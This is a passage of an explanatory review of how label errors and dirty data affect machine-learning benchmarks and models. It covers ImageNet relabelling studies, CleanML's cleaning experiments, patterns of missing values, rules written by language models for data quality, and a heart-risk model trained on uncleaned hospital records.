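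Hard and mislabelled images are difficult to separate because a model gets both wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. A later relabelling found wrong labels on 61 percent of them, compared with 11.1 percent of the full validation set. Only 11 percent of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

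This matters for benchmarks that developers build by keeping the examples that current models get wrong. Guo found that in ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, 32 percent of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of images that models got wrong, but its makers had people pick out the clear ones, and the rate there was about 10 percent, no higher than in ImageNet itself.

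### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

The 5.83 percent for ImageNet counts only errors that confident learning flagged. To estimate how many it missed, Northcutt and colleagues had at least two experts review each of 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images. The experts spent about 67 seconds per image, while the workers had spent five seconds. They found errors in 41 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the unflagged ones. Since 89 percent of all the test images were unflagged, the missed errors add about 14 points, for a total of roughly 20 percent.

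More than half of the unflagged images counted as errors fitted both labels. By the experts' figures, about 9 percent of all the images had a given label that was plainly wrong (0.11 × 28.3 + 0.89 × 6.9).

A much larger effort produced a similar result. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, so a single label could not fully describe them. The annotators had to revise the class definitions repeatedly.

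Newer searches rely on agreement between models. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, flagged an ImageNet label when two of the highest-scoring models both ranked another class above it. On half of the validation set, this method flagged most of the images that confident learning flagged, plus 994 others, and missed 82 that confident learning flagged. Annotators who checked a sample confirmed 66.5 percent of the flags raised only by the pair of models and 53.7 percent of those raised only by confident learning.

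So agreement between models found far more errors and was right more often. The comparison favours it somewhat, since it used two models and confident learning used only one. Also, annotators were told to mark the given label wrong if they could confirm a model's label but lacked the information to judge the given one.

After the cleaning, a combination of two other top models scored 96.3 percent, up from 90.1. Part of that gain is automatic, because the cleaning discards images that two strong models got wrong, and other strong models probably misclassify many of the same images, including correctly labeled ones.

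Errors also spread to new benchmarks built on old ones. Using only images on which two models agreed, Volkov and colleagues estimated that six test sets derived from ImageNet had error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reappear in later tests for language models, sometimes in many variants.

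### Whether the errors change which model looks best

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 published ImageNet models with the original labels and again after correcting or removing the errors, and the ranking hardly changed. When they scored the same models only on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a new label, the ranking nearly reversed.

| Model | Agreement with the wrong labels | Agreement with the corrected labels |
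|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (a large network) | 19.6% (1st of 34) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| ResNet-18 (a small network) | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

With 1,000 classes, a model would almost never match a wrong label by chance. NASNet did so for one image in five, so it must have picked up some of the labellers' habits. For example, the 2019 paper estimates that labellers gave 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles the broader label "projectile". A network with more parameters can learn finer patterns of this kind. Developers may also have chosen the designs of newer networks because those designs scored well on the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues did not separate these causes.

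The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the replacement label that workers saw was the top guess of a ResNet-50, which may favour similar networks. The same reversal on CIFAR-10 was also measured on 18 images, of which the small VGG-11 got 12 right and the larger VGG-19 got 7.

But the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. EVA-02 had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models they tested, but the lowest, 35.6 percent, on pictures that each showed a single class and had a wrong original label. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that trailed EVA-02 by 19 points on the original labels, scored 46.1 percent on those pictures.

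A test set with more errors could therefore put the wrong model on top. Corrected accuracy is a weighted average:

(1 − N) × accuracy on the sound images + N × accuracy on the relabelled images,

where N is the share of relabelled images. N was 2.9 percent in ImageNet, and Northcutt and colleagues report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once it reaches about 9 percent.

This threshold looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the relabelled images, so for the two to tie when those images make up 9 percent of the test set, ResNet-50 would have to lead by only 0.9 points on the rest (0.09 × 8.7/0.91). The standard versions of these networks are about six points apart on ImageNet, which would put the tie at around 40 percent. The reversal can happen in principle, but for a pair this far apart it probably takes a very dirty test set.

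Much less label error is enough to reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. On the original labels, EffNetV2 scored 87.1 percent and SigLIP2-g scored 86.7. With the labels of Volkov and colleagues, EffNetV2 scored 88.2 percent and SigLIP2-g scored 89.0. Part of the change comes from the new scoring, which accepts any class present in the picture.

The ranking changed more for text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the systems' rankings before and after correcting part of the BIRD benchmark.

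The error rate alone does not predict whether label errors will change how models rank. A third of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard had no correct answer, but Guo found that correcting the answers moved the top ten models by two places at most. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount do not change the ranking. It changes when only some of the models have learned the errors.

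### Removing suspect labels from 870,514 apps

A program that finds wrong labels can also help delete them from training data. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang did this on CIFAR-10 after adding artificial errors to the training labels, and their method beat seven others. Their test had two advantages that real datasets seldom offer. The artificial errors depended only on the class, as the method assumes, and they added none to the test labels.

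*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) looks for suspected wrong labels in a dataset for predicting which apps Google will take down. An app is labeled "removed" if it had vanished from the store by a second observation and "stable" if it was still there. The dataset doesn't record why an app vanished, so a game withdrawn by a developer who lost interest gets the same label as an app taken down for breaking the rules. A spam app that Google has yet to catch is labeled "stable".

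It is at least clear where the labels in these benchmarks came from. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined 141 papers that built a classifier, and 39 of them did not state whether people had made the labels. Only six of the 45 papers with new human labels reported having several people label each item.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three detectors. One flags apps that are unusual for their label, one flags apps whose nearest neighbours mostly have the opposite label, and one flags apps whose label differs from the prediction of a simple model that did not train on them. Of the 392,954 apps flagged by at least one detector, only 7,598 were flagged by all three. The researchers then deleted the flagged apps from the training set, retrained the main model and measured its AUC.

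| Apps deleted from training | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Unusual for their label | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Unlike their neighbours | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Unlike the model's prediction | 185,451 | 0.7681 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 |

No deletion helped, and the large ones clearly did harm. Flipping the labels that all three detectors flagged changed the AUC by between −0.0055 and +0.0001, depending on the settings. The smallest differences mean little because Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests.

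One explanation is that the apps on which all the detectors agreed were under 1 percent of the data, too few to affect the score much even if every one of those labels was wrong. The larger sets included many apps that were merely difficult, which the model needs to learn the boundary between the classes. Some healthy-looking apps vanish, and if a detector deletes most of those from the training set, the model learns that healthy-looking apps stay. The smaller size of the dataset cannot be the cause, since training on a balanced subset of 100,000 apps gave an AUC of 0.7937.

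The test set is also a problem, because its labels come from the same two observations and so contain the same kinds of error. A model trained on perfect labels would predict that a harmless app stays, and it would be marked wrong whenever the developer had withdrawn that app. These errors could hide any benefit from cleaning the training data.

Keeping a test set secret does not prevent wrong labels if they come from the same process as the public ones. *SALUS* (2026) found that text-to-SQL systems with scores too close to separate on BIRD's public questions kept the same order on its hidden questions far more often than chance would predict. Shared annotation errors would produce this pattern, but so would small real differences in skill.

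The number of flagged apps with wrong labels is also uncertain. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model on only the apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, where random guessing gives 0.5, so it tended to rank apps in the wrong order. They take this as a sign of systematic mislabelling. But two of the detectors select apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern, and a model trained on such apps would rank them in reverse even if every label were right.

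The better evidence from Dobles Montalvan and colleagues comes from outside the dataset. On the strictest criterion, flagged apps appeared at 0.43 times the expected rate among the removed apps that two malware scanners both judged malicious. This is consistent with developers having withdrawn many of the flagged apps voluntarily, although malware scanners would also not detect apps removed for spam. The researchers suggest reviewing a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set, which would allow a fair test of a model trained on cleaned data.

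## Cleaning the errors in business tables

Deleting suspect records did not help in the app dataset, but that was one dataset with one kind of error. Business tables also contain blanks, extreme values and repeated rows, and analysts have standard fixes for each. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) measured how often those fixes improve a model.

### How often cleaning helped

Li and colleagues collected 14 real datasets, including census records, Airbnb listings and restaurant data. The errors were also real, except that the team flipped 5 percent of the labels in four datasets because only one other had naturally wrong labels. They trained seven standard classifiers, from logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the columns, to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

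Each comparison used one dataset, one cleaning method and one model. Li and colleagues split the records at random, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, and recorded one score with cleaning and one without. They repeated this with 20 splits and used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain.

With 1,204 comparisons, chance alone would produce many apparent effects. Even if cleaning never made any difference, 20 independent tests with a 5 percent false alarm rate would give at least one false finding 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which ranks the results by strength and accepts only as many as keep the expected share of false findings among them below 5 percent.

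| Error | Comparisons | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Inconsistencies | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning helped in 35 percent of all the comparisons, hurt in 14 percent and made no clear difference in the rest. These figures show how often cleaning mattered but not how much. They may also overstate how often it helped or hurt, because the t-test treats the 20 splits as independent even though they reuse the same records.

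### Why cleaning can fail

The result for wrong labels combines the effect of correcting training labels with the effect of correcting test labels. When Li and colleagues corrected the training labels, the model improved in 19 percent of comparisons and got worse in 22 percent. When they kept the model the same and corrected the test labels, which affect the score directly, the score rose in 75 percent of comparisons.

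Some of the 75 percent may be artificial, because the correction method was confident learning, and test labels changed to suit one model tend to agree with other models too, whether or not the changes are right. On the clothing dataset, the only one with naturally wrong labels, automatic correction hurt in 9 of 14 comparisons. Correction by people gave a better model than the automatic method.

Outliers are harder to clean than blanks because some of them, like the salary of 205,000 in the employee table, are correct. Li and colleagues could not check whether the outliers they replaced were real errors.

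The choice of detector mattered a lot. One common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and cleaning with it made no clear difference in 90 percent of comparisons. This rule can miss an extreme value because that value also inflates the standard deviation. For example, a table might list salaries of 40,000, 50,000, 60,000, 70,000 and, through a typing error, 6,000,000. The mean is 1,244,000 and the standard deviation about 2,378,000, so the typing error is only two standard deviations from the mean and the rule misses it.

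A rule based on the middle half of the values flagged many more outliers, and cleaning with it helped in 59 percent of comparisons. But Li and colleagues tested both models on records cleaned by the same rule, which favours the model trained on cleaned records. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a record based on the most similar ones, gained most often, because one extreme value can make two similar records look far apart.

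Removing duplicates did harm when the software mistook different records for copies and deleted useful data. A simple check for repeated identifiers did harm in 11 percent of comparisons. ZeroER, a more elaborate program that estimates whether two records describe the same thing, flagged more false duplicates and did harm in 34 percent.

Inconsistencies are different spellings of one value, such as "CA" and "California". Merging them never hurt and seldom helped. A model usually treats each spelling as a separate category and can learn the same pattern for both if each is common enough. Merging should matter more when each spelling appears in only a few records.

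Developers can test several cleaning methods on validation data and keep the best one. For outliers, this eliminated all the cases where cleaning did harm. For duplicates, the chosen method still did harm in three of eight cases.

### Three patterns of missing values

Most of these models cannot accept a blank cell, so Li and colleagues could not use the uncleaned data as a baseline for missing values. In those results, "helped" means that imputation, or filling in the blanks with estimates, beat deleting every record with a blank. Deletion can discard most of the records. If 10 percent of the cells are blank in each of 19 columns, and the blanks fall independently, only about 14 percent of the records are complete (0.9¹⁹).

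Whether imputation works depends on why the values are missing. Suppose a company has five employees with an average income of 50,000.

| Employee | Branch | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 20,000 |
| Ben | North | 30,000 |
| Cleo | North | 40,000 |
| Dan | South | 60,000 |
| Eva | South | 100,000 |

**Missing completely at random.** A clerk loses one of the five employees' forms, and each form is equally likely to be the lost one. The analyst fills the blank with the mean of the other four incomes. This gives a company average of 52,500 if Cleo's form is lost and 37,500 if Eva's is. Across the five possible losses, the mean of these company averages is 50,000, the correct figure. However, the filled-in value is always the mean of the others, so the incomes vary less than they should. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a quarter too low on average. This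 weakens any link a model could learn between income and something else.

**Dependent on other columns.** The southern branch uses an old form that loses either Dan's or Eva's income, with equal probability. Filling in the mean now gives a company average of 47,500 or 37,500, which is 7,500 too low on average. The analyst can avoid this by using the branch column to fill the blank with the other southern income, which gives 58,000 or 42,000 and is correct on average. Statisticians call this pattern "missing at random", although the blanks are not spread evenly over the table.

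Whether a value is missing can depend on the value itself. For example, Eva leaves her income blank because it is high. Filling in the mean gives a company average of 37,500, and using the branch column gives 42,000. Both are too low, and collecting more forms does not correct either error, because high earners are always the ones who leave the blank. The analyst needs information from outside the table, such as tax records.

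Eva's blank looks the same in all three cases. With more records, an analyst could check whether blanks are more common in the south, but could not tell from the recorded incomes whether people left out high ones. A model can still use the blanks. Li and colleagues fill blank categories with the word "missing". If their approach is extended to incomes by adding a column that marks the blanks, a model can learn that people who leave their income out tend to be well paid.

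### Why an elaborate repair tool did no better than the median

Li and colleagues also tested HoloClean, a research system that estimates the most likely value for each blank from the other columns and any reference data. Compared with deleting records, it helped in 38 percent of cases and hurt in 33 percent. Filling blanks with the median for numbers and the most common value for categories helped in 64 percent of cases and hurt in 5 percent. Each percentage comes from only 42 comparisons on six datasets, and Li and colleagues concluded that no imputation method was clearly better than the others.

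They do not explain the result directly. A likely reason is that HoloClean works from the same columns that the classifier sees. An estimate of Eva's income based on her branch and job title adds little that the classifier could not have learned from those columns. Filling in a blank also adds little when redundant columns already carry most of the missing information. The true value would add something new. On a dataset of baby products, blanks that people filled in by hand gave a better model than the best automatic method.

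Li and colleagues also point out that the true values are unknown, so repair programs usually aim for goals such as changing as few cells as possible, rather than for a better model.

### Adding errors to clean tables

Because nobody knew the true values in most of the CleanML datasets, a poor result could mean that the errors were harmless or that the repair was bad. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the errors by adding them to datasets themselves and leaving them unrepaired. They damaged nine datasets in six ways, in steps of 10 percent, and tested 15 algorithms, five each for classification, regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping records without labels). For classification and regression, they damaged the training data, the test data or both.

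| Type of damage | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | high | high | high |
| Wrong feature values | high | high | high |
| Wrong labels or target numbers | high | high | low |
| Duplicate rows | low | moderate | low |
| Several spellings of one value | low | low | low |
| Unequal class sizes | moderate | moderate | low |

In CleanML, Li and colleagues seldom gained anything by cleaning duplicates or inconsistent spellings. Budach and colleagues likewise found that adding these errors did little harm, except in small tables. In a dataset of 1,000 loans, extra copies lowered the scores of some classifiers because they gave too much weight to a few borrowers.

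In regression, doubling the missing values, wrong features or wrong target numbers more than doubled the loss in performance, which is worse than "garbage in, garbage out" predicts. Errors did less harm in classification. Training data with up to 40 percent missing values caused no significant loss, and with 20 percent of the training labels wrong, most classifiers lost no more than about 10 percent of their score. The scoring may explain part of the difference. A classifier only has to rank the right answer highest, whereas the regression score depends on squared errors, so a prediction that is twice as far off is penalized four times as much.

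The effect of errors also depended on the algorithm. Budach and colleagues added random noise to the prices in a table of 15,157 used cars. Linear regression hardly got worse, because the noise averaged out over so many cars. Decision trees got much worse, because a tree can keep splitting the data until a prediction depends on a single car, and it then reproduces the error in that car's price.

Missing values did the most harm when they appeared only in the test data. Budach and colleagues marked each blank with an impossible value, such as an age of −1, and a model trained on complete records had never learned what −1 meant. Models trained on data with similar gaps performed better. A company whose live data will have blanks may therefore get a worse model if it trains only on complete records.

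Budach and colleagues tested only the mildest pattern of missing values, in which cells are missing completely at random. Their choice of marker for those cells could also exaggerate the damage. They note that −1 and −1000 might have different effects, and a linear model would respond far more strongly to −1000.

### Credit scores that rose with dirtier data

Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, ran a similar test on about 28,600 loans, training models to predict which borrowers would default. The paper reports F1 scores for nine classifiers. An F1 score is close to 1 only if a model finds most of the defaulters and raises few false alarms. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates two groups mainly by their averages, scored 0.83 on the clean data.

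| Error added to the training data | Score at 30% | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate rows | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Missing values (one column at a time) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Outliers (one column at a time) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Random wrong values (one column at a time) | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Wrong labels lowered the score of all nine classifiers. This was to be expected at 50 percent, which is the limit for two classes.

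The other rows are hard to believe. Maurino suggests that mild damage can stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, but random copies of rows add no new information and barely change the averages this method relies on. Four unrelated kinds of damage all raised the method's score, so it is more likely that the run on clean data was set up differently or scored unusually low. The result for wrong labels is more credible because it agrees with the other studies, but it comes from a single dataset.

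### Choosing the cleaning to suit the model

Li and colleagues suggested designing cleaning methods to improve the model directly. Berti-Equille (2026) tried this for TabPFN v2 in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*. TabPFN v2 is pretrained on artificial tables and makes predictions by taking the labelled rows of a new table as input. Berti-Equille removed 15 percent of the values at random from ten datasets, then compared ways of cleaning the data.

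| Cleaning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.841 |
| Best sequence found by search | 0.843 |
| Standard full clean (fill in means, rescale columns) | 0.807 |

The search tried 20 sequences of cleaning steps for each dataset and picked one using a separate random forest model. Picking with TabPFN itself gave almost the same accuracy, although the two methods picked the same sequence only 31 percent of the time. Many sequences were therefore about equally good, and none was noticeably better than leaving the data alone.

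TabPFN v2 already rescales its inputs and marks which values are missing. Filling in missing values with means beforehand removes those marks, which may be one reason the standard cleaning did worse. Deleting rows would also do harm, because the model relies on the labelled rows it receives, and small tables have few of them.

Berti-Equille also compared several ways of scoring the cleaning automatically, and some of them rewarded useless cleaning. One score multiplied the share of filled cells by a measure of how many rows remained, so any imputation got the top score, however bad its guesses. Another penalised changes to the data, so the highest-scoring choice was to do nothing. A program that optimises such a score can produce a complete and tidy table without improving the model.

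### When cleaning recovers almost everything

Cleaning works better when the errors are large and leave recognisable traces. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) examines tables that software compiled from scientific papers. These tables contain misread digits and mistaken units, much like business tables filled from scanned forms.

Manoj and colleagues made artificial tables of about 1,300 measurements of 400 imaginary materials and added errors to 15 percent of the measurements, so they knew which values were wrong. They then trained a model to predict the property of new materials. The right-hand column below gives the typical factor by which its predictions were too high or too low.

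| Training data | Average error, in powers of ten | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.132 | 1.36 |
| No errors, but cleaned anyway | 0.139 | 1.38 |
| 15% errors, cleaned | 0.136 | 1.37 |
| 15% errors, not cleaned | 0.175 | 1.50 |

Cleaning recovered about 90 percent of the accuracy lost to the errors. The errors hurt accuracy so much because the model's loss was the squared error. A value that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 is three powers of ten off and adds 9 to the loss, while a typical correct value adds about 0.0019. One such error therefore adds as much to the loss as nearly 5,000 correct values.

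Cleaning the error-free table made the model slightly worse, because the detectors wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of its values and removing them discarded useful data. As data improves, a larger share of the values a detector flags are good. In the tests, 85 percent of flags were right when 15 percent of the values were wrong, but only 55 percent were right when 5 percent of the values were wrong. Manoj and colleagues therefore recommend giving suspect values less weight or having people check them, rather than deleting them. Giving them less weight worked almost as well as cleaning, with an average error of 0.140.

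Errors did even more damage to rankings. Researchers often search such a table for the material with the highest value, and an error that multiplies a number by 1,000 puts it at the top. At an error rate of 15 percent, 89 percent of the twenty largest values were wrong, and cleaning reduced that to 1 percent. A bank that looks for its richest customers in an uncleaned table could easily have the same problem.

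Manoj and colleagues chose the mix of errors and made the property fairly easy to predict, which helps a model find values that do not fit. The percentages would differ for a real table.

### Finding what caused an error

Manoj and colleagues group errors by the trace each cause leaves in the data, because the trace determines which check can find them. Their examples come from a real table of optical materials.

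| Cause | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | A value stored ten times too small | Compare it with other reports or a physical law |
| A number that is not a measurement | A crystal direction, "110", stored as a reading (the paper gives 15.5) | Compare it with similar materials |
| Lost or misread condition | "5 kV/cm" stored as a temperature of 5 K | Look for identical records with different values |
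| Value quoted from another paper | A known constant attached to the wrong material | Check the source text and search for copies |

Knowing the cause of an error can make it possible to repair. When several papers report the same quantity, the software compares each value with the median, which a few extreme errors barely move. If a value is very close to 10 or 100 times the median, the likely cause is a wrong unit or a lost decimal point, and the software can divide by that factor. In the artificial tables, this brought 92 percent of such values close to the true number. In a business table, a salary about one-twelfth of the expected amount would suggest that someone had entered monthly instead of annual pay.

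The comparison needs at least three reports, and it fails if most of them copied the same mistake. Physical laws can help in these cases because they link different measurements of the same material. The real table had a value of 10.73, but two other measurements implied 103. The mismatch exposed a unit error and suggested the correction.

Errors that produce ordinary-looking values are harder to find. Together, the checks found every unit error in the artificial tables, but only 55 percent of the values assigned to the wrong material. In the real table, a person took 112 values that had passed the automatic checks, compared them with a reference set, and found 30 faulty. Simple extra checks would have caught 21 of the 30.

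### Rules written by language models

Companies mostly catch errors with rules, such as "a postal code has four digits". Someone has to think of each rule, and errors that no rule covers go unnoticed. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the missing rules. Their main example comes from the Austrian Post, where confusing Linz with Lienz can send a parcel to the wrong place.

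When a bad record causes a failure, the system gives it to the language model with a description of the table and the format for rules. The model proposes several rules, and four filters remove any that do not run, are incorrect, do not generalise to other records or duplicate another rule. The model never has to read the whole table, which Glock and colleagues consider important because reading millions of records would be expensive and could break privacy law. They cite earlier work in which language models became much less accurate at finding errors in real company tables, which are large and depend on internal knowledge.

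The filters are necessary because a rule can look sensible and still be wrong. One of the paper's example rules accepts a street name only if it is "Unknown", the reverse of what the company needs. Another rejects postal codes that begin with "A-", such as "A-1220". This catches two of the three bad codes in the example table but misses "A6020", which has no hyphen. A rule requiring exactly four digits would catch all three.

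In tests on five datasets with up to nine types of error, the final rules worked on new records without raising false alarms. How many errors they caught depended on the type of error and how much the prompt revealed about it. The rules only detect errors, so a person or another program still has to repair them.

The Austrian Post has a reason to fix "A-1220" even though inconsistent spellings barely affected the classifiers in the CleanML and Potsdam studies. A classifier learns from thousands of addresses and can treat both spellings as the same place, but the post office has to deliver to each address.

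## A heart-risk model trained on uncleaned hospital records

Hospital records contain most of the kinds of error found in the employee table, across thousands of columns that nobody has time to check. Doctors therefore tend to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease with calculators that use a short list of carefully measured facts. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi had reason to distrust these calculators, because earlier studies suggested that tools based on Western patients underestimate the risk in younger Emiratis. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* (Lee-St. John, Kanwar and colleagues, 2024) describes their alternative, a model that learns from nearly everything in the hospital's records, with no manual cleaning.

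### What went into the model

The records cover 558,105 adults between April 2015 and September 2023. None had a stroke or heart attack on record before their first visit. Each of the 3.4 million rows describes one patient in one month when they had a visit. For each row, the model estimates the patient's chance of a first stroke or heart attack in the next 12 months.

The database contained more than 32,000 possible inputs, including about 15,300 diagnoses, 9,300 procedures and 2,600 laboratory tests. To save computing power, the team reduced most of them to yes or no. For example, the model's inputs included whether a patient had taken a blood test, but not the result. The team reasoned that most of the information in the result could be inferred from the rest of the record. If the test shows diabetes, a diagnosis, an appointment with a specialist and a prescription usually follow. By the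 same logic, an error in one of those entries does not change the others.

A program then kept the inputs whose link with the outcome was unlikely to be chance, and dropped risk factors so rare that a random tenth of the patients might include nobody who had them. This left 966 inputs for the earliest model and 4,150 for the latest. Each model was a small neural network. The team penalised large weights and stopped training early to keep the network from learning the errors in detail.

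The program did automatically trim the most extreme 0.1 percent of values at each end of numeric columns such as blood pressure and mark blanks in an extra column, one of the options for missing values discussed above.

### How well it predicted

For each of the 66 months from April 2017 to September 2022, Lee-St. John and colleagues trained a new model using only the records that existed by then, ranked the patients who visited that month by risk, and checked what happened to them over the next year. The AUC was between 0.830 and 0.909.

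In September 2022 the model's AUC was 0.874. Of 45,293 patients, 1.37 percent went on to have the outcome, including 27 of the 100 patients the model ranked highest and 22 of the next 100. An alarm set at an estimated risk of 5 percent would have caught 38 percent of the patients who later had the outcome, and it would have gone off for 4.4 percent of those who didn't. Because far more patients didn't have the outcome, about 240 of the roughly 2,200 warnings would have been correct.

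Lee-St. John and colleagues report that performance improved as the data grew, but their evidence is only partly convincing. The AUC rose while the hospital was seeing more low-risk patients, who are easy to rank below the sick ones. It peaked in November 2021, when the group was unusually large and only 0.75 percent of it had the outcome. Correct predictions among the top 100 fell from an average of 26.6 in the first 12 months to 24.0 in the last 12.

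The comparison with existing tools is even weaker. The study cites QRISK3, a calculator that British doctors use, which had an AUC of 0.888 when its developers tested it and 0.710 on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research project. Nobody ran QRISK3 on the Abu Dhabi patients. QRISK3 also predicts risk over ten years instead of one, and UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Age is one of the strongest predictors of heart disease, so ranking people of similar age is harder than ranking all adults. The team also didn't train a model on a cleaned version of the records, so the study shows that uncleaned data can produce a useful model, but not how much better or worse a model trained on cleaned data would have been.

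### Many imperfect signs of a few hidden states

In March 2026, Lee-St. John and two co-authors published a theory of why the model worked. *From Garbage to Gold* starts from the idea that a few hidden states, such as a weakening heart, cause both the outcome and the many things a hospital records. Each recorded item is then an imperfect sign of a hidden state in two separate ways.

Measurement error is a mismatch between the record and the facts. Structural uncertainty, as the paper calls it, would remain even if every record were perfect, because some people with a weak heart are not short of breath and some people with a healthy heart are. Cleaning the breathlessness column removes only the measurement error. Adding columns for other signs of a weak heart can reduce both.

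Suppose a patient either has a weak heart or doesn't, and a sign points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. The hospital records the sign correctly five times out of six. The record points to the right answer when the sign and the recording are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6, or 70 percent, of the time. Perfect recording would raise this to 80 percent, the most that cleaning could achieve.

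Several such signs with independent errors can be combined by majority vote. With eleven signs, the majority is right if at least six are right. Adding the probabilities of exactly six through exactly eleven correct signs gives 92.2 percent.

| Number of signs | Majority right, records with errors | Majority right, perfect records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 94.2% |
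| 11 | 92.2% | 98.8% |

The model does better with eleven dirty columns than with three clean ones, but worse than with five clean ones, and it does best with eleven clean ones. *From Garbage to Gold* agrees that many clean columns would be ideal. It argues for dirty data because cleaning by hand takes so much work that a team doing it will end up with few columns.

The paper proves a general version of this. With *m* signs, the chance of misjudging the hidden states is at most e^(−*m*R), so this bound shrinks exponentially as signs are added. R is larger when the signs are more informative. A copy of an existing column doesn't count as a new sign, because it repeats the same errors. With several hidden states, a simple vote isn't enough, and the model has to weigh combinations of signs, as neural networks and random forests can. Even perfect knowledge of the hidden states would leave some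 uncertainty about the outcome, because not everyone with a weak heart has a heart attack within the year.

Psychologists have long made this argument. Each question on an intelligence test is a poor measure of intelligence. The test uses many questions because the total is more reliable than any single answer.

### When the errors share a cause

The calculation above assumes the errors are independent. Suppose a faulty data import swaps "yes" and "no" in all eleven columns for one patient in ten. For those patients, the majority is right only when it would otherwise have been wrong, which is 7.8 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 92.2 + 0.1 × 7.8, or 83.7 percent.

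If the same number of swaps occurred independently in each column, each sign would be right 66 percent of the time and the majority of eleven would be right 86.8 percent of the time. That is only a little better than with shared swaps, but the gap widens as signs are added. With 101 signs, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time if the swaps are independent and 90 percent if they are shared. When swaps are shared, adding more columns from the same import can't raise accuracy above 90 percent, because the vote is wrong by a wide margin for one patient in ten.

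A fault that affects everyone is less harmful. If the import swapped the answers for every patient, a model trained on those records would learn the reversed meanings and again be right 92.2 percent of the time. The worst case is a fault that affects half of the patients, with nothing in the records to show which half. Accuracy is then 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. *From Garbage to Gold* also concludes, more generally, that the damage depends on how uncertain the model is about which records the fault affects.

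The paper's advice follows from this. A hundred sensors from ten manufacturers may be safer than a hundred from one, even if each sensor is worse, because one manufacturer's fault then affects only some of the columns. Recording where each measurement came from also helps, since a model can use that information to infer which patients a fault affected.

### When the outcome is wrong

Extra columns don't protect against systematic errors in the outcome. Lee-St. John and colleagues give the example of staff who enter a diagnosis of high cholesterol to help an insurance claim through. When the diagnosis is an input, this habit does no harm if it stays the same over time, and it may even help prediction. But when the diagnosis is the outcome, the model learns to predict the billing habit. *From Garbage to Gold* uses the term "malignant overfitting" for cases where one habit affects both the inputs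 and the outcome. The model finds a strong pattern that also appears in the test set, because the outcomes there contain the same error. The paper therefore recommends spending the cleaning budget on the outcome column.

The Abu Dhabi team chose stroke and heart attack partly because staff are less likely to enter such severe diagnoses for billing reasons. But the codes they used also cover angina, long-standing coronary disease and brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, whose diagnosis leaves more room for judgement.

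Patients whose strokes were treated at another hospital count as healthy in both training and testing, unless someone later adds the strokes to their records. Frequent visitors have fuller histories and are probably also more likely to return to the same hospital in an emergency. The model could therefore have partly learned to predict who comes back. The study does not measure how large this effect is.

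### DNA classifiers that broke down

A month before the theory appeared, *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* reported experiments in which dirtier training data made models steadily worse. The classifiers had to identify whether a 101-letter piece of DNA came from an adenovirus, the virus that causes COVID-19, or the related SARS virus. Their input was how often each of the 64 possible three-letter combinations occurred in the piece. Four types of classifier trained on 5,869 undamaged pieces got between about 75 and 86 percent of new pieces right.

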